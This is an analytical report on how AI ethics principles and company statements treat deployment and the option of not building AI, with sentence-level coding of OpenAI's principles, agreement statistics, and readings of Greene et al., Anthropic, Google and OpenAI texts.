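*AI Lifecycle Stages*, from the AI Risk Initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how a language model assessed documents, most of them laws and standards, for their coverage of six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. Risks came up most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, rather than with collecting and processing data.

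The Initiative calls this a "post-hoc framing" of risk and recommends more attention to the data stage. In Kuehnert and colleagues' review, data collection and processing were among the stages with the most tools, and deployment was among those with the fewest. The difference may reflect who produces each kind of document. Legislators tend to deal with products already on sale or in use, while many people who make fairness tools specialise in data and statistics.

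The MIT results also need some caution. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance*, the collection held more than 1,000 documents in March 2026, most of them from the United States, and a systematic validation of the language model's work was still under way. The collection is maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an earlier pilot. To choose a model for it, the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the best-performing model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 950. Six documents are enough to rule out a model that classifies badly, but they might include very few examples of a rare category.

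Companies write many values statements, and they both make and sell systems, so there is no obvious reason to expect their statements to resemble the tools more than the laws. None of these studies gives the share of values statements, or of their text, that concerns deployment decisions, and there may be no published figure.

Anyone counting how much of these documents concerns design and how much concerns deployment would have to deal with a stock phrase. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a 2026 paper that argues for including animals in such documents, describes them as offering fairly general advice on the "design, development, deployment, and running" of AI systems. This is a fair summary of hundreds of texts, but many of them use similar strings of words themselves. A coder who accepted any mention of deployment would have to count a document as covering it even if the word appeared only once,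 in such a string.

### A worked example: OpenAI's 2026 principles

*Our principles*, by Altman, is short enough to code sentence by sentence, which makes it a useful example of how much the rules matter. The coding is this report's own illustration. One person did it, and others would place some of the sentences differently.

The five numbered principles contain 31 sentences, not counting their titles, the introduction or the closing paragraphs. Each sentence has one code for its main subject, and a sentence that only continues the previous sentence's point takes the same code. "Access" means who gets AI and how freely they can use it. "Action by others" includes work that OpenAI wants to share with governments, other companies or society.

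| Main subject | Sentences | Share of 31 | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 6% | OpenAI needs to make safe systems and do good work on alignment |
| How to deploy | 8 | 26% | OpenAI deploys systems iteratively and learns from the results |
| Whether to deploy | 2 | 6% | OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2 |
| Building more | 3 | 10% | The world needs huge amounts of AI infrastructure |
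| Access | 3 | 10% | Everyone should have easy-to-use AI with a lot of computing power |
| Action by others | 5 | 16% | Defence against new pathogens has to involve the whole of society |
| None of these | 8 | 26% | People have different needs |

Only two sentences in this document are mainly about design, while ten are mainly about deployment, so the complaint that ethics documents are mostly about algorithms does not apply to it. OpenAI had less reason to discuss design here because it also has the Model Spec. The counts would probably be different for a company that puts everything in a single document.

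If any mention of deployment counts, the ten sentences in the two deployment rows qualify, or 32% of the text. A coder could reasonably add the three sentences on access, because deciding who gets a system is part of deploying it, raising the share to 42%. A search for forms of "deploy" and "release" would find five sentences, or 16%. It would miss, for example, the sentence about using AI models to secure critical infrastructure, which describes a deployment without using either word.

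If a sentence instead counts only when it states a condition for not deploying, the total falls to one or none (3% or 0%).

In one of the two sentences on whether to deploy, Altman recalls that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. (A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.) In the next sentence he calls this "a misplaced worry" and credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from each release. The plainest reference to holding a system back is therefore part of a story about OpenAI worrying too much. In the table, it counts as one sentence on whether to deploy, just as a promise to hold back the next model would.

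The other sentence is harder to classify, and so is one of those in the "how to deploy" row.

### Two hard sentences

Under the principle of empowerment, Altman writes that OpenAI has "a responsibility to build and deploy [AI] in a way that minimizes harm". The first half of the same sentence is about giving users very broad latitude. A coder could justify filing the sentence under access, design (because of "build") or how to deploy. The table files it under how to deploy because its main clause is about how to build and deploy AI, and the sentences after it are about caution and constraints.

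OpenAI's sentence about minimising harm is worded as if OpenAI will build and deploy something, and it places the responsibility in how OpenAI does so. A police supplier could make the same promise about its face matcher, sell it to every force that asked, and point to the training it gave the officers, and nobody could show from the sentence alone that the supplier had broken its word. The sentence could also be read as covering whether to deploy, since the way to minimise harm from a system that would do great harm however it was released would be to keep it back. The next sentences give this reading some support, because they include preventing catastrophic harm and "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty".

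In the second sentence, the last one under resilience, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our ...".

This statement is the closest the five principles come to a stop condition. Read naturally, the word "before" implies that OpenAI would wait if the problems remained unsolved. The statement also covers societal problems, which a test of a model's abilities might never detect.

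However, the sentence is a forecast ("We expect there will be periods"), which is easier to abandon than a promise. It doesn't specify which problems would be serious enough or who would decide that they had been sufficiently solved. "Our work" might mean releasing a model, training the next one or both, so even a coder who accepts the sentence as a stop condition can't be sure that it is about deployment. A coder could also reasonably have chosen "action by others", since the sentence is also about collaboration.

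The table counts it under "whether to deploy" because its most distinctive subject is whether to go ahead or wait. Under the strict rule it should probably score zero, because a reader couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI was obliged to wait on any particular day. A more generous coder could reasonably give it a one.

Existing coding rules also give different results for this sentence. Hagendorff required at least a paragraph on an issue, so it would pass because it is a paragraph by itself. The MIT project scores documents' coverage from 1 to 3. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses those scores, explains that good coverage requires clear and specific references with at least multiple sentences of description. Any single sentence would fail that standard, even one as firm as "We will not sell face recognition to the police". That seems a poor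 result for a rule meant to find serious commitments, though the rule was not written for values statements.

### The unit that researchers count

The unit of analysis, the piece of text that receives a code, can be a sentence or something else. The same coding of OpenAI's principles gives very different shares if the unit is larger than a sentence.

| Unit | Total | Units with any mention of deployment | Share |
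|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Paragraph | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| Numbered principle | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Most of the topic counts in the previous section counted documents. That works for finding out how many organisations mention privacy at all, but it is a bad choice for deployment, because a document that mentions deployment once in passing counts the same as one entirely about deployment. If a generous coder accepted the "before proceeding further" sentence, that one sentence would be enough for OpenAI's text to score 100%, even under the strict rule.

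Smaller units have a different problem. A coder who split sentences into clauses could give the "build and deploy" sentence three codes instead of choosing one, but the total would then depend on where someone decided each clause begins. Small units also give repetition more weight. Of the eight sentences on how to deploy, one is about minimising harm and two elaborate on it. If Altman had joined these three with semicolons, OpenAI would have made the same commitment, but the deployment share would have dropped from 32% to 28%.

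A researcher could reduce this problem by counting commitments instead of text. Each thing the organisation undertakes to do or not do would count once, however many words it took. This would work fairly well for the question of whether to deploy, but it would make coding harder, because identifying separate commitments takes more judgement than identifying sentences.

### How far coders agree

When coding depends on judgement, researchers usually have two people code some of the text independently and then compare the results. The simplest measure is the percentage of units on which they agree. This can overstate how reliable the coding is, because two people who coded without reading the text would still agree on some units by chance.

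Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose, using invented figures, that two coders mark whether each sentence in a set of values statements is about deployment, and each says yes to about 28% of the sentences. If they answered at random at that rate, they would both say yes about 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28) and both say no about 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72), so they would agree by chance about 60% of the time. If they actually agreed on 85% of the sentences, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, meaning they achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

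A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. There is no natural cut-off between good and bad, though many researchers would consider 0.625 acceptable for a difficult category and disappointing for an easy one.

Kuehnert and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale but can handle more than two coders. Two of them independently labelled a small part of their collection and reached 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles. They then split the rest between them, checking in frequently. The scores are high, especially since the researchers acknowledge that deployment and monitoring often overlap. But the scores measure whether two people applied the definitions in the same way. Both could agree that a tool belonged under deployment without considering whether it helped anyone decide not to deploy.

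Even careful coders would find it harder to reach a high kappa on the strict rule, because so few sentences meet it. If one coder accepts "before proceeding further" as a condition for not deploying, and the other accepts nothing, they agree on 30 of the 31 OpenAI sentences, or 97%. But chance agreement is also 97% because both coders say yes so rarely, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero.

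With so few positive cases, a single disagreement can lower kappa from perfect agreement to no better than chance. A research team could get a steadier figure by pooling sentences from many organisations until it had a few dozen candidates, or by reporting separately how often the coders agreed on sentences that at least one of them marked. Dropping every category with a low kappa might well remove the only one in the codebook that could record a refusal to deploy.

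## Frame analysis: whether the statements leave room for not building

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) closely reads the statements of seven organisations to find out what their writers treated as open to argument and what they treated as settled. Counting sentences would have required deciding beforehand what a refusal to build would look like. The paper concludes that the writers treated the decision to build as settled. The statements discuss how to build AI well, and none "offers 'not building' as an alternative".

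This is mostly right about the seven organisations, though some of the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It is much less true of what non-profits have published since.

### How the study worked

Greene and colleagues took their main idea from *The Moral Background* (2014), a history of business ethics by the sociologist Gabriel Abend. Abend separates moral claims from the assumptions people must share to argue about them. "Face recognition should work equally well on everyone" is a moral claim, and a company and its critics may well disagree about it. The moral background consists of assumptions about what an ethical problem is, how to establish that one exists, and who should deal with it. A company and a critic arguing over a face recognition system's error rates already agree on much of this, and perhaps also that the system will exist.

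To find such assumptions, Greene annotated the statements and built a list of categories while reading, a procedure called inductive coding. For example, a passage that drew attention to academic credentials got the code "expertise". That code later expanded to cover any decision that seemed to need expert knowledge, and then split into kinds of expertise, such as technical and legal. Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the resulting themes and looked for differences between the organisations, some of which led the team to recode passages. Greene did the first round of coding alone, so there was no second set of codes to compare it with, and the paper reports no agreement statistic.

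The texts in the sample range from OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015 to *The Toronto Declaration* of May 2018. The Partnership on AI, the organisation with the most corporate members, set out its commitments in a list of *Tenets*.

| Source | Who was behind it | What Greene and colleagues quote |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, with universities and civil-rights groups as second-tier partners | Tenets and web pages |
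| Montreal Declaration | Academics and interested industry practitioners in Montreal | Questions for discussion and proposed principles |
| Toronto Declaration | Human-rights non-profits | The declaration |
| OpenAI | A non-profit at the time, with backing from investors and companies | The 2018 Charter |
| Center for Humane Technology | Former technology insiders who object to addictive design | Its website |
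| FATML, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | Computer scientists, statisticians and ethicists | Calls for papers and a set of principles |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon, the police supplier formerly called Taser | The board's announcement and the chief executive's remarks |

The sample is better described as seven organisations than as seven documents, and the texts differ greatly in kind. There is little reason for a call for conference papers to discuss whether a company should abandon a product. Stark worked for Microsoft, a Partnership member, so the paper was not entirely an outsiders' critique.

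### The seven themes

Four of the themes concern who takes part in the discussion and on what terms. Greene and colleagues found that the organisations treat AI's effects as objectively measurable and as a concern for everyone. The Montreal group's community of concern extended to "all sentient creatures". The statements then leave the measuring and the remedies to experts, mostly technical and sometimes legal. On its website, the Partnership on AI separated the engagement of "Experts" from that of "Other Stakeholders", a group that ranged from individual users to large corporations buying AI. Wide consultation gives the result legitimacy, even if the people consulted can't change much. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made clear that the company's ethics board had no veto over its plans. The theme that Greene and colleagues call "machine translation" is the idea that a moral machine is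 one that can explain itself, which more or less adds the AI to those consulted.

The other three themes bear directly on the decision to build.

Greene and colleagues call one of the frames "values-driven determinism". The organisations describe AI as a huge change to which people can only react, but also as something people make according to their values. The Partnership on AI said that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. The Montreal group asked what kinds of discrimination AI might create, as if its effects were outside human control, and then whether its development should aim to reduce inequality, which implies that someone directs it. Greene and colleagues suggest that the writers resolve this contradiction by dividing people into experts, who decide how AI turns out, and everyone else, who adapts.

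The Partnership may well have been right about jobs, but a forecast about AI in general does not settle whether to build a particular product. Somebody was always likely to write good face-matching software, but that does not mean any given company had to write it or sell it to a given police force. In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) considers determinism Greene and colleagues' most noteworthy finding and makes a similar objection. "AI" is an umbrella term for many techniques, products and fields, so it cannot arrive all at once like a single object. Anyone who claims to design according to values has also admitted to having choices, including the choice not to pursue a particular business model.

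Greene and colleagues write that the organisations frame doing something new as a moral imperative, while not doing something is "only a suggestion, if mentioned at all". They say this even of the Toronto Declaration, which calls for extra care with data about some groups but takes for granted that somebody will collect it.

Under "design as locus of ethical scrutiny", Greene and colleagues report that no organisation asked for business decisions to be scrutinised as closely as design decisions. The Montreal group raised the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle it drew from this was about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. The Center for Humane Technology attacked the whole business of capturing people's attention, but mostly proposed changes to product design, many of which Facebook and Google had already adopted. Attard-Frost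 and colleagues later found much the same neglect of business in 47 guidelines, which is some evidence that it was not peculiar to these seven organisations.

Some of the emphasis on design, though, comes from the sample, because Greene and colleagues set out to study high-profile statements "endorsing ethical design". People who think a technology should not exist tend to write petitions against it rather than statements of this kind.

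"Better building" follows from the neglect of business. If nobody may question whether a product should be on sale, the only remedy for a bad system is to build a better one. The Montreal group asked whether an autonomous agent should be able to run an abattoir or kill an animal, which could obviously be answered "no", but its proposed principles were about designing AI to serve social goods. Smith told the Washington Post that it would be "both naive and counterproductive" to say the police shouldn't have these new technologies.

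Greene and colleagues illustrate this omission most clearly with face recognition. After researchers showed that commercial systems did badly on darker skin, Microsoft publicised its work to improve them. The technologist Nabil Hassein asked whose interests would be served by systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people". More accurate systems address the researchers' criticism but strengthen Hassein's objection. Hassein was asking whether anyone should have such a system, and a company that treats this as another complaint about accuracy will respond by improving the product.

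### Checking the wording

The evidence that the organisations barely mention refusal rests on a few passages, and these are short enough to check.

Amnesty International and Access Now prepared the Toronto Declaration, and according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018), Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed it by the launch. Greene and colleagues call one of its sentences the "only gesture toward not building" in their sample. They quote the launch text correctly, but the sentence is now firmer on the declaration's website. The current text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, still gives its publication date as 16 May 2018.

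| Subject | Launch text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, where the risk of rights violations is too high or impossible to mitigate | "should consider not deploying" the application | "should not deploy" the system "in that context" |
| States, and tools that discriminate or otherwise harm human rights | "must refrain from using" them | "must refrain altogether from using" them |
| States, and "black box" systems in high-risk contexts | should "refrain from using them" | should "refrain from using these systems at all" |
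| Developing and using machine learning | states and companies should promote it "to help people" exercise their rights | they should promote it "where they help people" do so |

Two of these rows are evidence against Greene and colleagues' claim that, apart from the sentence about companies, there are no red lines "for state or corporate actors". Even at the launch, the drafters told states not to use tools that harm human rights, and not to use unaccountable black-box systems where the stakes are high. The second instruction would have applied to a police force that wanted a face matcher whose results nobody could examine.

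The drafters used "must" for states and "should" for companies partly because they were applying human-rights law, under which states have obligations and companies have a less binding "responsibility". But that does not explain the word "consider". The same part of the launch text says companies "should assess" the risk of discrimination and "should consult" the people affected, yet when the risk is too high to mitigate, they need only consider not deploying. Greene and colleagues were right about the wording of this sentence, and the drafters seem to have come to agree with them.

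Both versions of the sentence are about deployment, so a company could comply and still build the face matcher, test it, find the risks unacceptable and shelve it. The current wording also applies only to "that context", so the company could sell the matcher for use in another.

The Partnership on AI, by contrast, did address building. The last item under the sixth of its eight *Tenets* commits members to "opposing development and use" of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. Greene and colleagues call this the Partnership's only red line. But opposing a system's development means saying that nobody should build it, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that no statement offers "not building" as an alternative. They may have meant that no statement offers it as a general option, available for systems that break no convention. That narrower claim is a fair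 reading of the tenets.

The tenets also don't fit the contrast between imperatives and suggestions well, because nearly everything in the document is a suggestion. The Partnership's members "will seek to ensure" that AI benefits many people, are "striving to understand" those affected, and "endeavor to uphold" the whole list. "Opposing" is fairly firm by comparison.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

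OpenAI's Charter is the hardest case, and Greene and colleagues' treatment of it is the weakest part of their paper. They describe OpenAI as responding to the arrival of AGI by collaborating on "value-aligned, safety-conscious" projects. The Charter uses that phrase in a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" such a project if it comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The paraphrase leaves out the promise to stop competing.

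In its wording, the promise is plainly an exception to Greene and colleagues' account. OpenAI introduces it with "we commit", as it does its other main undertakings, and says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. In the same document, OpenAI also commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Greene and colleagues do not discuss this very broad prohibited-use clause.

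OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing only if another project is close to building AGI, and then to help that project finish. This is a weak exception to the claim that the statements leave no room for not building. If every AGI project made and kept the same promise, there would be fewer projects but still an AGI. The Charter calls the timeline to AGI uncertain, but it never describes a circumstance in which nobody should build it. It also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", which comes close to claiming an obligation to build.

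The seven organisations set more limits than Greene and colleagues reported, and worded some of them firmly. None treated deciding not to build as an ordinary option for a company with a promising product and a willing buyer. That part of the conclusion still holds, and the lack of an agreement statistic doesn't weaken it much, because anyone can read the texts and look for a counterexample. The list of themes is less reliable, since another team could easily have found five themes or nine in the same material.

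The cut-off date also mattered because it excluded Google's principles. Greene and colleagues ended their sample in May 2018 and mention that the principles appeared afterwards. Google's prohibited-use clauses would have been the clearest red lines in the study.

### Non-profits that asked for refusals

In October 2018, a few months after the sample ended, The Public Voice published its Universal Guidelines. The twelve principles include a duty to terminate a system that has escaped human control, as well as two prohibitions. No institution may "establish or maintain" a secret profiling system, and no national government may "establish or maintain" a general-purpose score for its citizens or residents. The guidelines also say that institutions should deploy an AI system only after evaluating its purpose, benefits and risks.

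The Public Voice's explanatory memorandum goes further and addresses the decision to build. It says that a central purpose of the evaluation is to decide "whether an AI system should be established" at all. It also states directly, rather than as something to consider, that "the project should not move forward" if the assessment reveals substantial risks. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels* (2018) reports that more than 150 experts and 40 organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, endorsed the guidelines.

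The prohibitions have gaps. The prohibition on scoring covers only national governments, and the memorandum leaves private scores to competition and regulation. The prohibition on profiling applies most naturally to whoever runs the system. A police force that secretly kept profiles of protesters would break it, but the company that sold the face-matching software might argue that it had not established a profiling system.

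The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A company that trained such a system would breach the prohibition even if it never released it. The statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. According to the institute, signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

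The comments collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) suggest that the signatories do not all want the same thing. The actor Stephen Fry sees "no need" to pursue superintelligence, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it "completely unnecessary". The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell leave room for building it. Bengio wants to "safely advance toward superintelligence" by learning to design systems that cannot harm people, which Greene and colleagues would surely have classed as better building. Russell says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures. The statement suits all four because it prohibits building but includes conditions for ending the prohibition.

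*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the call and adds to it. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a coalition behind it that ranges from the conservative Steve Bannon to progressives, labour unions and faith groups. The coalition wants independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, and says nobody should design AI that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down. This second demand rules out building such systems, just as Google's promise not to "design or deploy" certain things rules out building those.

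The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, supported the declaration through its Tech Institute and attached its own statement. In it, the institute directly rejects determinism, warning against conceding "that AI adoption is inevitable". But it then demands that workers have a say in "when and how" companies develop and deploy the technology, without mentioning whether companies should do so at all.

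These texts show that a short public document about AI can include the option of not building it and attract tens of thousands of signatures. They are weaker evidence about organisations that make AI. The Future of Life Institute was not planning to build a superintelligence, so it gave up nothing by calling for a prohibition. Its statement is a demand to governments and companies, and only loosely a values statement. Greene and colleagues drew mostly on bodies made up of technologists and firms working on AI, which would have to give something up if they refused to build it.

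### Later readings of how companies talk

More recent analysts have mostly turned from principles to what executives say. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, and Amodei hedges far more. Barkett nevertheless finds that both men disclaim the role of prophet and then prophesy, present AGI as the next stage of history, concede risks within an optimistic story, and make their companies seem indispensable without presenting them as businesses.

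Barkett's point about alternatives is close to the one Greene and colleagues made. Futures in which AGI comes more slowly, or under different institutions, "simply do not appear" in the two chief executives' statements, even as something to argue against. Because the two companies compete and have reason to sound different, Barkett infers that the shared pattern comes at least partly from their position, though he allows that imitation and market pressure may also contribute.

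Two essays are thin evidence for this. Barkett chose them because they share a genre, the hopeful essay about the future, and writers in that genre seldom consider not building the technology they describe. A similar essay by someone without an AI company would have been a useful comparison. If the same four moves appeared there, they would be features of the genre rather than the companies. Barkett also says that his method cannot show whether readers believed what the essays claim.

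*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) addresses the problem of small samples by surveying a whole collection of executives' statements as well as examining particular features closely. It argues that a small group of executives uses public platforms to define what people consider "possible, desirable, and inevitable", and that the wider discussion has moved from safety and ethics towards rapid action since the launch of ChatGPT. If so, the organisations that Greene and colleagues studied may have been writing at an unusually cautious time.

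Rehak (2026), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, wants to replace such stories with one in which AI is a tool that people direct and society has to govern. This makes AI a choice again, but it does not settle which tools to make. Writers on refusal have tried to answer that question. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) builds on work that favours "refusing rather than reforming" some AI systems, and applies it to what it calls Impossible AI, systems that could never do what their makers claim. Some of that earlier work holds that software that predicts individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them is illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise. On this view, a police force offered a program marketed as able to spot future criminals from their faces would have no reason to ask for a fairer version.

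*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) studies why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, and treats ethical concerns, such as discrimination, privacy, lost jobs and energy use, as one category of reason among several. Not building is therefore fairly normal for an organisation. Greene and colleagues' finding is about what organisations are willing to put in their values statements, which may be a poor record of their actual decisions.

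### Principles as a first step

Even the critics usually see some use in principles. Greene and colleagues call it "no small concession" for people in the industry to accept that technology is open to ethical criticism, since it was common in Silicon Valley to insist that technology is neutral. Alpsancar thinks self-regulation by industry is bound to fail, but still sets out a reasonable case for written codes. Outsiders can hold a company to them, and they can set standards above the legal minimum and offer guidance where technology has moved faster than the law. The media scholar Luke Munn attacks AI principles as vague and unenforced, but Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* explains that he does not want an ethical vacuum and would like people to think harder about the problems before they deploy anything.

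Medicine is the usual precedent for starting with principles and working towards practice. Alpsancar draws on the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who argues that principles work in medicine because doctors share a professional identity and a common aim, and are strictly regulated. Software developers have much less of this. On that view, principles could still be a first step for AI, but professional bodies and legislators would have to take most of the later steps.

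Greene and colleagues worry instead that the first step may hinder the next. They fear that companies will turn their critics' objections into something the critics no longer recognise, as when Microsoft treated complaints about face recognition as a reason to make it more accurate. An organisation that has published principles about building well can point to them when asked why it is building at all.

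One way to judge between these views is to look at what happens after a statement is published. Amnesty International and Access Now drafted the Toronto Declaration, which asked companies to consider not deploying a dangerous system. They later told companies not to deploy it, which is how a first step should work. Google went the other way in 2025, when it removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Commercial interest may explain the difference, since Amnesty International and Access Now had no facial recognition product to sell.

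## Close reading: the reasons AI companies give for building

AI companies explain why they build AI mostly in charters, strategy posts and essays by chief executives, rather than in their lists of principles. They give six main reasons: AI is coming anyway; its benefits are too large to forgo; safety research needs the most capable models; a careful developer should lead instead of a careless one; democracies should lead; and wide access to AI requires more products and data centres.

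These reasons can support claims of different strength. A company can claim that it has a duty to build, or only that building is permissible, all things considered. Other companies claim neither and assume that building will happen, which leaves only the "better building" that Greene and colleagues described.

### AI is coming anyway

The premise is that somebody will develop powerful AI soon, whatever this company does. The conclusion is that the company would prevent nothing by not building it.

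Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the premise that AI will keep advancing rapidly. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and more computation made models predictably better. Models had already overcome several expected obstacles, such as difficulty with logical reasoning. Training also cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so companies could afford much larger training runs. Anthropic admitted that its view might be "completely wrongheaded" and that its own work might have biased it, but progress since then has largely matched the forecast.

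However, a correct forecast of progress doesn't establish that the progress will happen "whatever this company does". Computation grows because companies buy it. In the same post, Anthropic mentions that members of its founding team led the effort to train GPT-3, which it calls arguably the first modern large language model, so the forecasters had helped create the trend they were extrapolating.

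Anthropic's later texts differ in how firmly they state the premise. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the coming period a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is more careful. It calls Anthropic's decision to develop a technology the company considers dangerous "a calculated bet", and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. That passage gives no reason to build if the condition is false.

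### The benefits are too large to forgo

The premises of this argument are that AI will do enormous good and that people will miss out on that good unless someone builds AI. Amodei (2026) makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years.

Companies are less consistent about which benefits they mean. Google's *Why we focus on AI* lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate forecasting, and then Search, Maps, Android and Pixel phones. A duty to cure diseases would be easier to defend than a duty to improve a phone. Google also defines responsibility to include helping to improve people's lives as well as reducing risks. By that definition, a company that declines to build something useful might be failing to act responsibly, even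 if it harms nobody.

This reason also fits badly with the previous one. If AI is coming anyway, so are its benefits, and a company that stays out deprives people of very little. A company that builds can still claim to bring the benefits sooner, or to bring better ones, but those are smaller claims and need their own evidence. Amodei handles the problem by presenting two alternatives, writing that not building deprives humanity of benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first applies if everyone holds back, and the second if only some do. Neither quite covers the decision Anthropic's founders faced, which was whether one American company should hold back while its American competitors carried on.

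### Safety research needs frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable models of their time. Anthropic's argument in *Core views* can be set out in four steps:

1. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods change as models grow.
3. Safety research therefore needs frontier models.
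4. So there must be an organisation that works with frontier models and puts safety first.

The first two steps were reasonable in 2023 and still are. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI makes a similar claim from experience, reporting that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Researchers need access to a frontier model, but they could in principle get it from a company that already has one, or from a government. Anthropic adds that an organisation has to learn how to put safety research into real systems quickly, which an outside research group could do less easily. The case for selling the model also assumes that the research costs more than donors will pay. Askell and colleagues state a version of this premise when they write that commercial success lets Anthropic do research on frontier models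 and influence the rest of the industry.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a shorter argument with a similar gap. It states that to deal effectively with AGI's effects on society, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". But a company can do more than advocacy without leading the field. It could, for example, stay a year behind the leaders and study their mistakes.

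Unusually, *Core views* also describes when nobody should build advanced AI. Anthropic distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios according to how hard safety turns out to be. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic would then try to prove the danger and warn others. Because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic says it should act as though it may be in this scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise.

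Read strictly, that puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. Anthropic evidently reads it less strictly, as a reason for caution and more research, since it has kept building. The post doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough in either direction.

### Democracies should lead, and everyone should have access

Google made the democratic argument in the February 2025 post announcing its revised principles. It wrote that there is a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". It concluded that companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

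Most readers in a democracy would probably prefer democracies to lead. That preference does not establish that Google in particular must build AI, or what it should build. A democracy might also keep its lead by restricting chip exports or agreeing limits with its rivals. Police in a democracy can still misuse face-matching software. The post makes this argument just before announcing principles that no longer rule out weapons. The argument helps to explain that change, but "democracies should lead" is a much weaker claim than "democracies should have whatever their armed forces ask for".

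OpenAI's argument from access concerns power within countries as well as between them. In *Our principles*, Altman says that either a few companies will use and control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI prefers the second future and concludes that it should put general AI into as many hands as possible. That requires products and, for everyone to share in the prosperity, "huge amounts of AI infrastructure". Altman uses this to explain decisions he admits look weird, such as buying vast amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small.

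Altman contrasts control of superintelligence by a handful of companies with power decentralised through wide access to AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he omits a third option, a market of many competing providers. Wide access doesn't by itself decentralise power, because one company can still own the models, set the rules and cut people off. Altman also omits a future in which nobody builds superintelligence, which would prevent a handful of companies from controlling it.

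### Duty, permission or assumption

The companies' wording is often weaker than either their critics or their admirers suggest.

| Text | Key wording | Claim about building |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | "must be on the cutting edge" | A duty to lead in capabilities, but only as a means to its mission |
| Anthropic's *Core views*, 2023 | "necessary to do safety research" on frontier systems | Close to a duty for some safety-focused organisation; a prohibition in the pessimistic scenario |
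| Google's post, February 2025 | "democracies should lead" | A duty for democracies; Google's own building is assumed |
| Askell and colleagues, January 2026 | "better to participate" than to abstain | A permission, defended as a bet |
| Altman, April 2026 | "we need to build" products and infrastructure | A duty to build more; building AI itself is assumed |
| Amodei, September 2026 | not building "deprives humanity of benefits" | Close to a duty to build, with a duty to slow down |

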